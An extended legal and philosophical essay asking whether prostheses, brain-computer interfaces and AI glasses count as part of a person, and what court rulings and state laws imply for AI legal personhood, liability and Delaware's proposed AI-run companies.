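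In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if it would count as thinking had it happened inside the head. They added conditions so that the books in a library would not count. Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in their example, meets these conditions because he nearly always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds in it without checking.

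Under this theory, the AI glasses are a good candidate for being part of the user's mind, because they are a modern version of the notebook. The decoder on the company's servers is also a good candidate, since its location is irrelevant. An implanted hip is not a candidate, however firmly it is fixed in the bone.

Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes Chalmers as saying that, if the extended mind theory is right, stealing a smartphone is more like assault than theft. Chatterjee, in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, would treat unlawful damage to such objects as a violation of the body, comparable to battery or false imprisonment.

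### Is wrecking a laptop an assault?

Carter and Palermos (2016) give the most detailed version of the argument in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?* Their first premise is that deliberately harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is a personal assault. Their second is that a device outside the body can be such a part if its user has integrated it closely enough. They conclude that deliberately damaging an integrated device can be an assault. They argue that the law of assault should change if minds extend into devices, but they don't try to prove that minds do.

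They support the first premise with the English rule from *Chan-Fook* that bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's "mental and other faculties". They think this wording could cover parts that aren't biological. But the rule still refers to parts of the body, so a judge would have to accept that a laptop was part of its owner's body before the rule could apply.

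For the second premise, Carter and Palermos require continuous feedback in both directions. A list of phone numbers does not qualify, because its owner only reads from it. Pen and paper can qualify when someone uses them to solve a hard mathematical problem, since each line affects the next thought, which affects the next line. Carter and Palermos imagine two people whose laptops are ruined by the same malicious program. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. In their view, only the second owner has suffered an assault.

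This example shows a practical weakness, because the hacker did the same thing to both victims and could not have known who had customised what. Assault in English law requires the attacker to intend the contact or the fear of it, or to foresee the risk, so it would be odd for the offence to depend on how a victim had organised his folders.

A better example is the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born unable to see colour and has an antenna anchored in his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012 police at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull the antenna off. Carter and Palermos suppose that the police had damaged it and scrambled the colours he heard, without injuring his flesh. They say that calling this mere property damage would betray "bioprejudice", since anyone would call it assault to do the same to a sighted person's colour vision.

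Some also argue that the British passport agency has already recognised Harbisson's antenna as part of his body by letting him wear it in his passport photograph. *The body of law* (Bublitz, 2022) reports that the authorities refused to let him. Even if they had agreed, allowing a photograph is not a ruling on assault. Harbisson also doesn't need the theory of extended minds to show that grabbing the antenna would be a battery. It is fixed in bone, and the American rule from *Fisher* would cover an officer who grabbed even a hat he was wearing.

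One objection is that people can replace devices but not body parts. Carter and Palermos answer that, once bionic limbs worked as well as natural ones, this reasoning would have the alarming consequence that an attack in which someone lost an arm would be no worse than damage to their belongings. They add that the user's brain has adapted to the old device, so a victim might need long and distressing retraining with a new one. They concede that this is less true of today's laptops, whose owners can restore a backup within hours. In that case, they would worry more about attacks on the backup.

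The man with the AI glasses has a good answer to this objection. Carter and Palermos note that some people with dementia or brain damage use phones and social media accounts in place of their own memory. Losing a phone inconveniences a healthy person for a short time, but a man with dementia may no longer be able to learn how to use a new pair of glasses.

In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that the feedback criterion counts too many things as part of the mind, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. The criterion also conflicts with the common assumption that some thinking happens entirely in the brain. Ruiz Rivera further argues that calling the damage an assault either just relabels it or depends on a mistaken belief that people have a stronger moral right against assault than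 against property damage. The paper concludes that the theory can't reliably support legal protection.

The objection that "part of the person" is only a label is less convincing in law than in ethics, because the label has legal consequences. In England, the maximum sentence for actual bodily harm is normally much longer than for damaging a device worth less than £5,000, and a personal injury claim covers more than a property claim. Cognitive bloat, the problem of counting too many things as part of the mind, is more serious for judges. They need a rule that a police officer can apply on the spot, and an officer couldn't apply a test of "continuous feedback in both directions" that way.

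### What the user cares about

The philosopher Sean Aas offers a test that doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. As Register reports it, a device is a body part for moral purposes if it crucially supports the user's experience and ability to act, and the user feels "profoundly attached" to it. Something a person uses only briefly or could easily replace doesn't qualify. Sharpening a sleeping man's pencil doesn't interfere with his body, even if he uses the pencil to think.

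This test takes account of the dependence of the man with ALS, which the five legal tests don't. It might also cover the AI glasses if the man with dementia felt strongly enough about them. Its main difficulty in court is that users of the same device feel differently about it. Bublitz quotes one person who felt by the second day of training that a robotic arm had become "my arm", and cites research in which some defibrillator patients felt alienated from the device. Some people experience a healthy leg as foreign and want it amputated. If feelings decided the matter, the leg would not be part of them, and a surgeon would need no special reason to amputate it.

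Aas's test avoids the worst of this by also requiring that the device support the user's agency. But public attitudes may change what people feel. In *Brain–computer interfaces and disability*, Aas and Wasserman (2015) suggest that people might see BCIs less as aids for disabled users and more as general tools, like the internet, if almost anyone could use one to move distant objects. They argue that the effect on attitudes to disability could be liberating, oppressive or both, depending partly on whether people regard BCIs as body parts or tools.

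### Why Bublitz stops at the skin

Bublitz considers most of these tests and finds that none works alone. If everything under the skin were part of the body, a swallowed packet of cocaine would be too. If firm attachment were enough, a steel frame would have become part of the performance artist Stelarc's body when he hung from it by hooks implanted in his back. A test based on function would include a hospital ventilator, and it would then be hard to justify excluding the wiring that powers it.

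Bublitz concludes that bodies have several reasonable boundaries and that the law has to choose one. Bublitz favors the traditional boundary, which limits the body to flesh and blood and ends at the skin. Under this rule, most implants and prostheses would legally remain things.

Other people have interests in the devices that might count as part of a person. During a shortage of ventilators, doctors may have to decide which patient gets one. If the machine is already part of a patient's body, giving it to someone else is like taking an organ, and nobody can discuss whether reallocating it would be fair. Manufacturers and insurers need to know whether they still own what they have paid for. Strangers need to know whether an object is property or part of somebody's body.

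Users would still get protection on other grounds. Someone who makes a diabetic ill by taking her insulin has harmed her body, even though insulin is not a body part. Bublitz applies the same reasoning to devices in the "indirect interference argument". Destroying or withholding a device can violate bodily integrity if it leaves the user without an ordinary human ability, provided the user could reliably and rightfully use the device.

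Judge Greve of the European Court of Human Rights wrote something similar in *Price v United Kingdom*. A woman with severely shortened limbs went to prison for seven days, and the prison refused to let her bring the battery charger for her wheelchair. The court held unanimously that her treatment in prison was degrading. In a separate opinion, Greve wrote that "compensatory measures come to form part of the disabled person's physical integrity". That could mean that the wheelchair was part of the woman's body, but Bublitz prefers the more modest reading that taking away her means of moving interfered with her body.

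The indirect argument suits the speech BCI on the company's servers better than any of the five tests. Speaking is an ordinary human ability, so someone who deliberately cuts the connection interferes with the user's bodily integrity. A court can reach this result without holding that a data centre is part of him. The argument would also protect the man with dementia from someone who smashed his glasses. A healthy student who wore the same glasses to remember names at parties could claim only for property damage, because losing them would leave her with an ordinary memory.

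Bublitz acknowledges limits to the argument. A company that stops supporting a device interferes with the user only if it had a duty to continue. Criminal offences that require damage to bodily tissue may be too narrow to cover interference with a device. The argument also protects only against the loss of an ability, so it is of little help when a stimulator keeps working but makes its user a different sort of person.

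Bublitz would allow exceptions for devices closely tied to the user's identity, as long as this didn't unduly limit anyone else's rights. An official act of incorporation, a little like registering a change of name, could make an artificial arm or a pacemaker part of the body. Strangers could then learn of the device's status, but only by checking the register.

### Could a company own part of someone?

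Bublitz also co-wrote the 2025 article on a moratorium, which said that, according to many accounts, a brain implant and the AI running it become part of the person. The argument for this has a broad and a narrow version.

The broad version assumes that the body and the mind are both parts of the person. Artificial hips show that a body part needn't be organic, and it is hard to see why a part of the mind would need to be. If an implanted AI does something that would count as mental if brain tissue did it, the AI is part of the mind and therefore part of the person.

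The narrow version covers less but is harder to reject. To exercise rights independently, people need certain abilities, such as reasoning, controlling themselves and expressing what they want. Whatever gives someone those abilities must belong to them, or they wouldn't have the abilities. A speech BCI that lets a paralysed man express what he wants would therefore count as part of him, while an artificial hip wouldn't. The weak point is the word "belong", because a deaf man's sign-language interpreter also enables him to tell a court what he wants but is not part of him.

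If an AI were part of a person in law, the manufacturer would have to lose its ownership of the device, and probably some of its rights in the software, because nobody may own a person or any part of one. The user would need to be free to run, read and change the code and to control the data it produced. A licence agreement couldn't take those freedoms away. The manufacturer could still stop the user from copying the software for other people, because such copying has nothing to do with the user's control over himself.

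If the manufacturer kept its rights, it would own part of a person and could alter that part remotely. Suppose a company updates the language model behind a speech BCI, and the new version prefers polite words. When the user tries to swear at his brother, the device instead says that he is disappointed. Under the licence, the update might count as ordinary maintenance, but if the decoder is part of him, the company has done something closer to operating on him without his consent.

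Register tries to avoid both extremes by separating the software from the machine it runs on. A heart's water molecules are replaced over time, but it remains the same body part. In the same way, the running decoder could be part of the user's body while the server remained the company's property. The company could repair or replace the server without asking the user, so long as the decoder kept working. It would also have to guard against interruptions, perhaps by keeping backup servers in case of a fire or power cut.

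This fits the four devices well. The user whose decoder runs on the company's servers would get the same protection as the one whose decoder runs on the implant, and the company could replace a hard disk without permission. But updates are harder, because they change the software itself. Register allows that some changes may be too minor to count, but doesn't say how minor. A user could presumably consent in advance to security fixes, as patients consent to a course of treatment, and refuse a change to his vocabulary.

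It is also unclear which software is his. The company may tune one part of the decoder to his brain and run a single language model for thousands of customers. He could fairly claim the tuned part as his. A shared model can't be part of a thousand people at once if each is entitled to change it. Register leaves open whether users should have a say in where their software runs, which could matter if the company moved it to a country with weaker privacy laws.

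Bublitz's more cautious proposals work better for hardware. The law could transfer an implant to the patient and compensate the former owner, or leave ownership unchanged but make it unenforceable while the device is in use. Neither would help much with the servers an AI system runs on, and the owner of borrowed AI glasses could still ask for them back.

### Whose act is it?

Suppose the man with ALS has quarrelled with a neighbour and tries to tell the neighbour's wife, "I'll call him tonight". The decoder produces "I'll kill him tonight", which is played in the synthetic voice, and she phones the police.

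Criminal liability normally requires a voluntary act as well as a guilty state of mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, defines an act as a bodily movement. It does not count reflexes, convulsions or other movements as voluntary if they don't result from the person's own effort or decision. A man who hits a nurse during a seizure has not committed an assault, even though the arm is part of his body.

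The definition causes problems even when a BCI works perfectly. A completely paralysed woman could use one to make a robotic arm hit her carer deliberately, without moving a muscle. Few people would want to acquit her, but a conviction requires an act. Legal writers have proposed three candidates for what that act might be.

One candidate for the act is the firing of her neurons, which is a physical event in her body. One objection is that people don't decide to fire particular neurons. Another is that every private thought involves neurons firing, so this view seems to make thinking an act. The reply is that people don't decide to contract particular muscle fibres either, and that an offence also requires a result, such as the blow.

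Another candidate is her mental effort to move the arm. This matches how users operate a BCI, but punishing her for that effort looks like punishing a state of mind, which criminal law tries to avoid. A supporter can answer that wishing the carer harm is different from trying to hit her, and that only trying sets the arm in motion.

The remaining candidate is the movement of the robotic arm. A judge who considered the arm part of the user's body could call this a bodily movement and apply the ordinary rule. Her guilt would then depend on whether the arm counts as part of her, which seems wrong, because she would be just as blameworthy if she had used the same signals to drive a rented forklift truck into the carer.

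The mental effort is the best candidate, because it also explains why some users should be acquitted. When the decoder turned "call" into "kill", the man made an effort, but not to say "kill". The threat didn't result from his decision, and he didn't intend to frighten anyone. Either ground should be enough to acquit him. The recordings might help him prove it, if engineers can show that the signals fitted "call" about as well as "kill" and that the language model selected "kill".

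Some supporters of treating AI as part of the person accept that users would then be responsible for what it does, much as people are responsible for acting on impulses from their own unconscious. They argue that users can't claim the protection given to a body part without accepting the burdens. But a natural arm gets full protection as part of the body, and its owner still isn't guilty of what it does during a seizure. A decoder could likewise be part of its user without every word it produced being the user's act.

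The comparison with impulses works better for the brain stimulator, because the patient may be able to resist a desire it causes, whereas the faulty decoder gave the man with ALS no chance to intervene. Stimulation for Parkinson's disease has made some patients hypersexual. A patient who harasses a colleague in that state is still choosing to do it, and the colleague is entitled to be left alone wherever the desire came from. If the patient could have stopped himself, he is responsible, though a judge might pass a lighter sentence or prefer that doctors change the stimulator's settings. If the stimulator overwhelmed his self-control, he has a much better excuse.

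Unwanted completions fall between these cases. Suppose the user attempts "My doctor is" and pauses, and the system adds "a drunk". If the words appear on a screen and he chooses to have the voice read them out, he has adopted them, like an executive who signs a letter that an assistant drafted. He hasn't adopted them if the voice speaks them automatically, before he can review them. But if he has learned that the system tends to add words he doesn't intend, and he leaves the feature on during an important conversation, he could be at fault for leaving it on, as a driver with uncontrolled epilepsy can be at fault for getting into the car.

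A confirmation step would protect users from blame but slow down people who have waited years to talk at a normal speed. Finkelstein, in *Breaking the Silence with Direct-Speech Brain Computer Interfaces*, complains that designers still lack concrete ethical guidance, particularly for users with communicative disabilities. If faulty software produces words or movements that harm someone, that person may have a claim against the manufacturer, since European law now treats software as a product.

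The AI glasses raise the fewest difficulties. If they wrongly identify an umbrella as belonging to the man with dementia and he takes it, he isn't a thief, because he honestly believes it's his. It makes no difference whether the mistake came from his memory or from the glasses.

### Artificial hearts and legal death

Devices can also make it harder to say when a person has died, though an artificial heart poses little difficulty. Most American states follow the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model statute under which a person is dead when either their circulation and breathing or all the functions of their entire brain have stopped irreversibly. The statute doesn't require a natural heart. A woman whose surgeons have replaced her heart with a pump still has circulation, so she is alive, and no court needs to decide whether the pump is part of her.

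A patient whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning is dead in law, even if a mechanical pump is still circulating her blood or a ventilator is helping to keep her natural heart beating. Machines can take over the work of the heart and lungs without changing who counts as alive, partly because the law can rely on brain function instead.

There is no similar fallback for the brain. Suppose an injury destroys the part of a man's brainstem that drives his breathing, and an implant takes over the job. No doctor would call him dead while he is awake and talking. If the rest of his brain then fails permanently while the implant keeps regulating his breathing and temperature, whether "all functions of the entire brain" have stopped depends on whether what the implant does still counts as a function of his brain. What a ventilator does doesn't count, but an implant wired into the brainstem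 is more like the tissue it replaced, and the drafters had no reason to consider such a device in 1981.

British doctors look for the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. That makes this case easier, because a man who can never be conscious again doesn't count as alive just because an implant regulates his temperature. There would still be a dispute about whether he had lost the capacity to breathe, since the implant might let him breathe without a ventilator.

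A company with years of a user's recordings could use a language model to keep producing sentences in his voice after his brain has stopped. Under present law he would be dead, however convincing the sentences were. With no signals from his brain, the model would be predicting what he might have said, as a good impersonator can.

There is no agreed way to decide cases of gradual replacement. Bublitz mentions a 1969 courtroom story by the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which prostheses and implants replace a man piece by piece. If implants replaced his brain in the same way over 20 years, and he was awake and seemed himself throughout, his family might never notice a death. Some philosophers would say that he had survived, because his memories and character continued without a break. Others think that he would have died at some point and left a successor who sincerely believed he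 was the same man.

The wording of the death statute supports both views. If the brain's functions matter most, he did not die, because they never stopped, but if "brain" means living tissue, he died when the last of that tissue did. His life insurer, heirs and wife would all need to know which reading was right, and their interests would probably conflict.

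## What do these rulings imply for the legal status of AI?

Someone who receives one brain implant after another was already a person before the first. Under current law, an AI agent that has never been joined to anyone is software that somebody owns. To have rights and duties of its own, it would need legal personality, which is the capacity to hold them. Humans and companies have this capacity.

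The judges who ruled on wooden legs and pacemakers had no reason to consider AI systems. Other courts have considered them in disputes about whether AI can be an author, an inventor, an agent or a product.

### Author, inventor, agent or product

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which he said had made a picture on its own. He asked the US Copyright Office to register the picture with the machine as its author, and the office refused. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The ruling requires a work eligible for copyright "to be authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

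The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Declining to hear a case sets no precedent, and Morgan Lewis points out that the Court could still consider the question in future. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a law firm's note, therefore goes too far in concluding that the denial essentially applies the rule nationwide. Thaler had also given up the argument that he was himself the author, so the ruling doesn't settle how much a human must contribute.

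Thaler also lost in Britain. In 2018 he filed two patent applications for inventions that he attributed to an AI system called DABUS, and stated that he was not an inventor. The UK Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) because an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a human. Conventus Law notes that owning DABUS didn't entitle him to the patents either. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, as saying that the appeal did not concern whether the law ought to be wider.

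The British case is weaker evidence about legal personality than it looks. Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* explains that a non-human legal person can't be an inventor under the Act either. Thaler would therefore still have lost if Parliament had given DABUS the same legal personality as a company, which can own a patent and sue over it.

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its own chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could claim a bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

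In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said that Air Canada was in effect describing the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for the information it provided to customers.

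A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is sound. Air Canada would have struggled to avoid liability even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline, much as other judges have treated a prosthesis as part of its wearer, but here the classification made Air Canada liable instead of protecting it.

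In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued after he died by suicide following sexualised conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI platform. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead. She accepted that a chatbot app can be a product for liability purposes, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* adds that she refused, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

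No higher court reviewed either point. Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and several similar lawsuits without admitting liability. The judge then dismissed the case, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026). AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes what remains in dispute, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. The European Union's new product liability directive settles that question by treating software as a product.

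Moffatt and the Setzer family both needed a company to hold responsible, because their claims would have been worth little if the chatbots had been the only legally responsible parties.

### Laws that deny AI legal personality

Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These laws stop government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. Tennessee's governor signed a similar bill in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March, and legislators have proposed others in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

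*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of research on these bills, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced one since 2022. Many of the bills share nearly the same text, and they have met almost no organised opposition.

Some bills would do more than deny AI legal personality. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prevent Ohioans from marrying them. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming AI, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, who told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Democratic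 legislator in Kentucky is proposing a bill to confirm that AI can't be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability.

Keeping people and companies accountable is a sensible goal, but it doesn't require a ban on AI personhood. Moffatt won damages from Air Canada, and the Setzer family reached a settlement, without any statute on the subject. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* similarly argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm.

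A legislature can repeal its own statute, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it objects that each of these laws closes the question permanently. Florida's legislature similarly changed the law when it covered the artificial limbs that the state's judges had excluded. Ohio's declaration about sentience is harder to defend because, unlike who may sue or own property, whether a machine can feel is a question of fact that legislators can't settle by vote.

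### Protection that comes through a person

In all the device cases, a human was wearing the device, holding it or waiting to get it back. The manager who snatched Emmit Fisher's plate committed a battery because Fisher was holding it. If he had taken the same plate from an empty table, he would not have touched anyone. German doctrine protects an artificial hip as a body part while it is in the patient, but treats it as an ordinary thing once a surgeon removes it.

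These rulings do not imply any legal status for a free-standing AI. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires staff. Suppose one hacker wipes Luna's memory and another wipes the decoder that the man with ALS uses to speak. He can argue that the attack injured him, and a court might agree. The shop's owners can claim for their software and lost sales, but Luna has no claim, even if both systems were built on the same language model, because the law does not recognise Luna as a person who can be injured.

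An advocate for AI could reply that the judges never considered a device without a user, so they can't have ruled against one. The law also protects some things that aren't part of any living person. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of animals, which have some legal protection against suffering but aren't classed as persons. The dental gold in the Hamburg crematorium had no owner and no living wearer, yet German law punished the workers who took it.

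The law protects animals because they can suffer, and it protects ashes for the dignity of the dead and the feelings of the living. Someone who wants similar protection for an AI has to show that a comparable reason applies to it, and a ruling about a wooden leg doesn't show that.

*Against Coercion* (2026) draws a more direct analogy to the human body. It proposes giving AI systems legal ownership of their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and of the computing power they run on. Nobody could take these property rights away, just as nobody can take away a human's right to bodily integrity.

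The comparison mixes body and property, which the courts have kept apart. English and German law protect a living body because it isn't property, whereas people buy computing power and rent it by the hour. In the device cases, courts start with a person and decide which objects belong to them, while *Against Coercion* starts with the objects and needs a further argument that there is a person for them to belong to. That argument is harder to make because the paper leaves open how to count AI systems that can be copied. If an operator runs 500 copies of one model, the copies could be one owner of a single set of weights or 500 owners.

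The inference is correct about what the cases establish, but it leaves open whether an AI should ever have rights. A lawyer arguing that it should would have to find reasons outside these cases. A law like Utah's denies legal personhood only to the AI itself, so it shouldn't stop a court from treating a decoder as part of the man who depends on it, since he is already a legal person.

### Wood, metal and silicon

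Judges in California and Pennsylvania have treated artificial parts as parts of the body, and Missouri's statute does the same. These examples show that the law can protect more than flesh, so running on silicon isn't enough to exclude an AI from legal protection.

Not every court agrees. Arizona judges grouped David Schaffer's plastic and metal arm with objects like rocks and guns. But they were deciding whether he had used a weapon, and they didn't suggest that artificial material could never have legal protection.

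If material doesn't matter, perhaps function is enough to make something a person. The best support for this idea is the thought experiment about gradual replacement. If a man is still a person after implants have replaced his whole brain, an artificial brain can do whatever a person's brain has to do. It then seems arbitrary to refuse the same status to an AI that does all the same things but never had a biological brain.

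One reply is that the man would keep his status because he already had it. A court could treat him as the same person without deciding what an artificial brain can support in general. This reasoning would not extend to a new AI system, which has no earlier status to keep.

The functional tests in the device cases also depend on what a device does for somebody. John Driscoll's wooden leg counted because it let him stand up and drive his horses. A better leg that walked around a warehouse on its own would not serve as anyone's leg, so no compensation board would pay for damage to it.

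The two Thaler cases also count against using function as the test for legal status. Thaler said his machines had done the work of an artist and an inventor, but he lost because the statutes required a human. Under present law, then, doing what humans do isn't enough for legal status. It isn't necessary either, since a company is a legal person even though it can't paint, invent or even sign a letter except through someone or something else.

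Consciousness is a more plausible basis for human-like rights than function. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that such rights require unified, lasting conscious experience that includes feelings such as happiness and pain. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious because of how their networks are built. They add that even if these systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. They don't rule out consciousness in silicon systems with a different architecture.

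Experts disagree about whether AI can be conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* contrasts those who think the right computation would be enough, and that conscious AI may be possible soon, with those who think consciousness requires biology. *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, published in News From The States, criticizes the Ohio bill because it would decide by law whether beings of metal and silicon can have feelings.

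Rulings on prostheses can't resolve that disagreement, because none of them depended on whether the device could feel anything. They do show that what an AI is made of is a bad reason to deny it protection, but they don't supply a good argument for granting it.

### Neither a person nor a thing

Under the prevailing German doctrine, an implanted hip is no longer a thing, but it is not a person either. British law also allows for something outside its traditional categories. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, something can be personal property even if it is neither a physical object nor a right that people enforce through legal action, the two established kinds. Lawyers had worried that digital assets such as cryptocurrency tokens might not count as property because they fit neither kind.

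These examples suggest that legislators could create a status for AI that is neither person nor thing. It might, for instance, forbid some kinds of treatment without letting the AI own property or sue.

Neither example does much to support giving AI a legal status of its own. The German hip has no such status, because its protection comes from the patient's right of personality. The doctrine temporarily treats the hip as part of a person without changing the distinction between things and persons. The British Act adds a kind of property, so what it covers is still a thing. If the Act ever applied to an AI system, it would strengthen the owner's position.

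A better example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how the river became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle. The law recognises the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it, but doesn't describe the river as conscious.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, imagine a family that talks for decades to an AI trained on a late grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. Her great-grandchildren might come to regard it as an ancestor and feel obliged to look after it. A legislature could then protect the AI for the family's sake, without deciding whether it has feelings. But the case for giving the AI a legal status is weaker than the case for a river, because the company that hosts the AI could change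 what it says or charge the family more to keep it running. Restricting the company might protect the family better than giving the AI a status.

German dental gold has no owner after a cremation, which shows how careless legal categories can leave a thing unowned. An AI that was neither owned nor a person would be a worse problem, because it could keep acting. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim may have nobody to sue.

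The law can therefore add categories, and has done so several times. But a legislature that creates one for AI would have to write its rules from scratch, starting with who is responsible for what the AI does.

### Companies and ships

Courts can classify the same pacemaker differently in different disputes. AI might likewise receive rights and duties one at a time, depending on the problem, without ever receiving the full set that humans have.

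Leibo and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies put together for practical reasons, and think legislators can grant or impose each one separately. An AI could be subject to penalties without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. They reject the idea that an AI must either have every human right or be treated as a mere thing.

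Companies are the most familiar example of a partial bundle. They can own property, make contracts and pay damages, but they can't vote or marry. Hoel and Aguirre explain that the idea is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV's 1250 commentary on Church law, which treated monasteries as fictional persons with some rights. Since a monastery had no soul, its rights differed in kind from a human being's.

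Ships have an even smaller bundle. In many maritime disputes, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can have it arrested. If the owners don't come forward to pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to satisfy the claim. Leibo and colleagues explain that this practice developed because ships can do enormous damage while their owners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies. They suggest treating an ownerless AI similarly, by seizing its operating funds or having a court "arrest" its software.

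The law treats a ship as a thing when its owner sells it and as a defendant when it has rammed a pier. In both cases, the ship remains its owner's property and has no rights of its own. This resembles the way courts have handled prostheses, and it shows that something can have a legal duty without a corresponding right.

But a ship is a good defendant because it is valuable and there is only one of it. Seizing one copy of an AI agent may achieve nothing, because another copy can carry on elsewhere under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this problem to "phoenix companies", which close to escape their debts and reopen under another name. Their remedies include compulsory registration, an identity that an agent can't shed, and a deposit or insurance to cover damage. They take the deposit from Roman law, where a slave owner could give a slave a fund to trade with and was then liable only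 up to the value of the fund. The victim would claim against the deposit, so it would hardly matter whether the law called the AI a person.

### A company run by an AI agent

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a version of the partial bundle. A June 2026 draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company". An AI agent would run the business day to day, and a single owner, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business, would provide the capital. According to Quinn, nobody had yet introduced the bill in November.

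John Nay, the founder of the AI firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, presented the plan in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026). They argue that autonomous software will do business whatever the law says, and that giving it a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The companies would operate only in a supervised 30-month trial and would have to disclose their trial status to the people they deal with. Officials could suspend the companies or ask a court to dissolve them.

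The draft gives the AI agent itself little legal status. The company is the legal person, and the word "person" covers an AI agent only where the text refers to the company's manager. The owner may change the agent's training or dissolve the company at any time, and must be able to shut the agent down. In the June text, only the owner may start a case to enforce the company's rights. However, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the company can sue at the agent's direction, and the bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits.

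The agent's position is closer to a ship's than to a human manager's, except that a court would presume the agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequences a sensible human would have foreseen. The court would also presume that the agent and the company knew every fact the agent had stored or could derive from its training. A victim would therefore not have to prove what the agent actually intended or knew. The presumption of knowledge may be too broad, because a model trained on much of the internet could derive an enormous number of facts that no human manager would know.

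These presumptions make it easier to win against the company, but not against its owner. Owning the company doesn't by itself make the owner liable for its debts. If the company has adequate capital, the owner also isn't liable on the ground that the company acted as the owner's instrument or agent. The owner is liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully violate the law, or for letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose.

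### Would the makers escape liability?

Suppose an AI company in Delaware runs delivery robots. One of them hits a cyclist and causes $2 million of harm, but the company has only $200,000. Its capital may have looked adequate before the accident. The cyclist can take the $200,000 but, unless an exception applies, has no claim on the assets of the company's owner.

An ordinary limited company would protect its owner too. But when a human manager carelessly causes an injury, the victim can often also sue the manager personally, whereas an AI manager has no assets to pay damages with. The notices the company must give to people it deals with don't help the cyclist, who never dealt with it.

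Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, thinks such arrangements could fail on a larger scale. He treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many entities with little money in each. Many of them will also run on the same model, so a single defect can cause harm through all of them at once. The incentives of the model's developer therefore matter most, but under current liability rules the developer bears only a small share of the damage.

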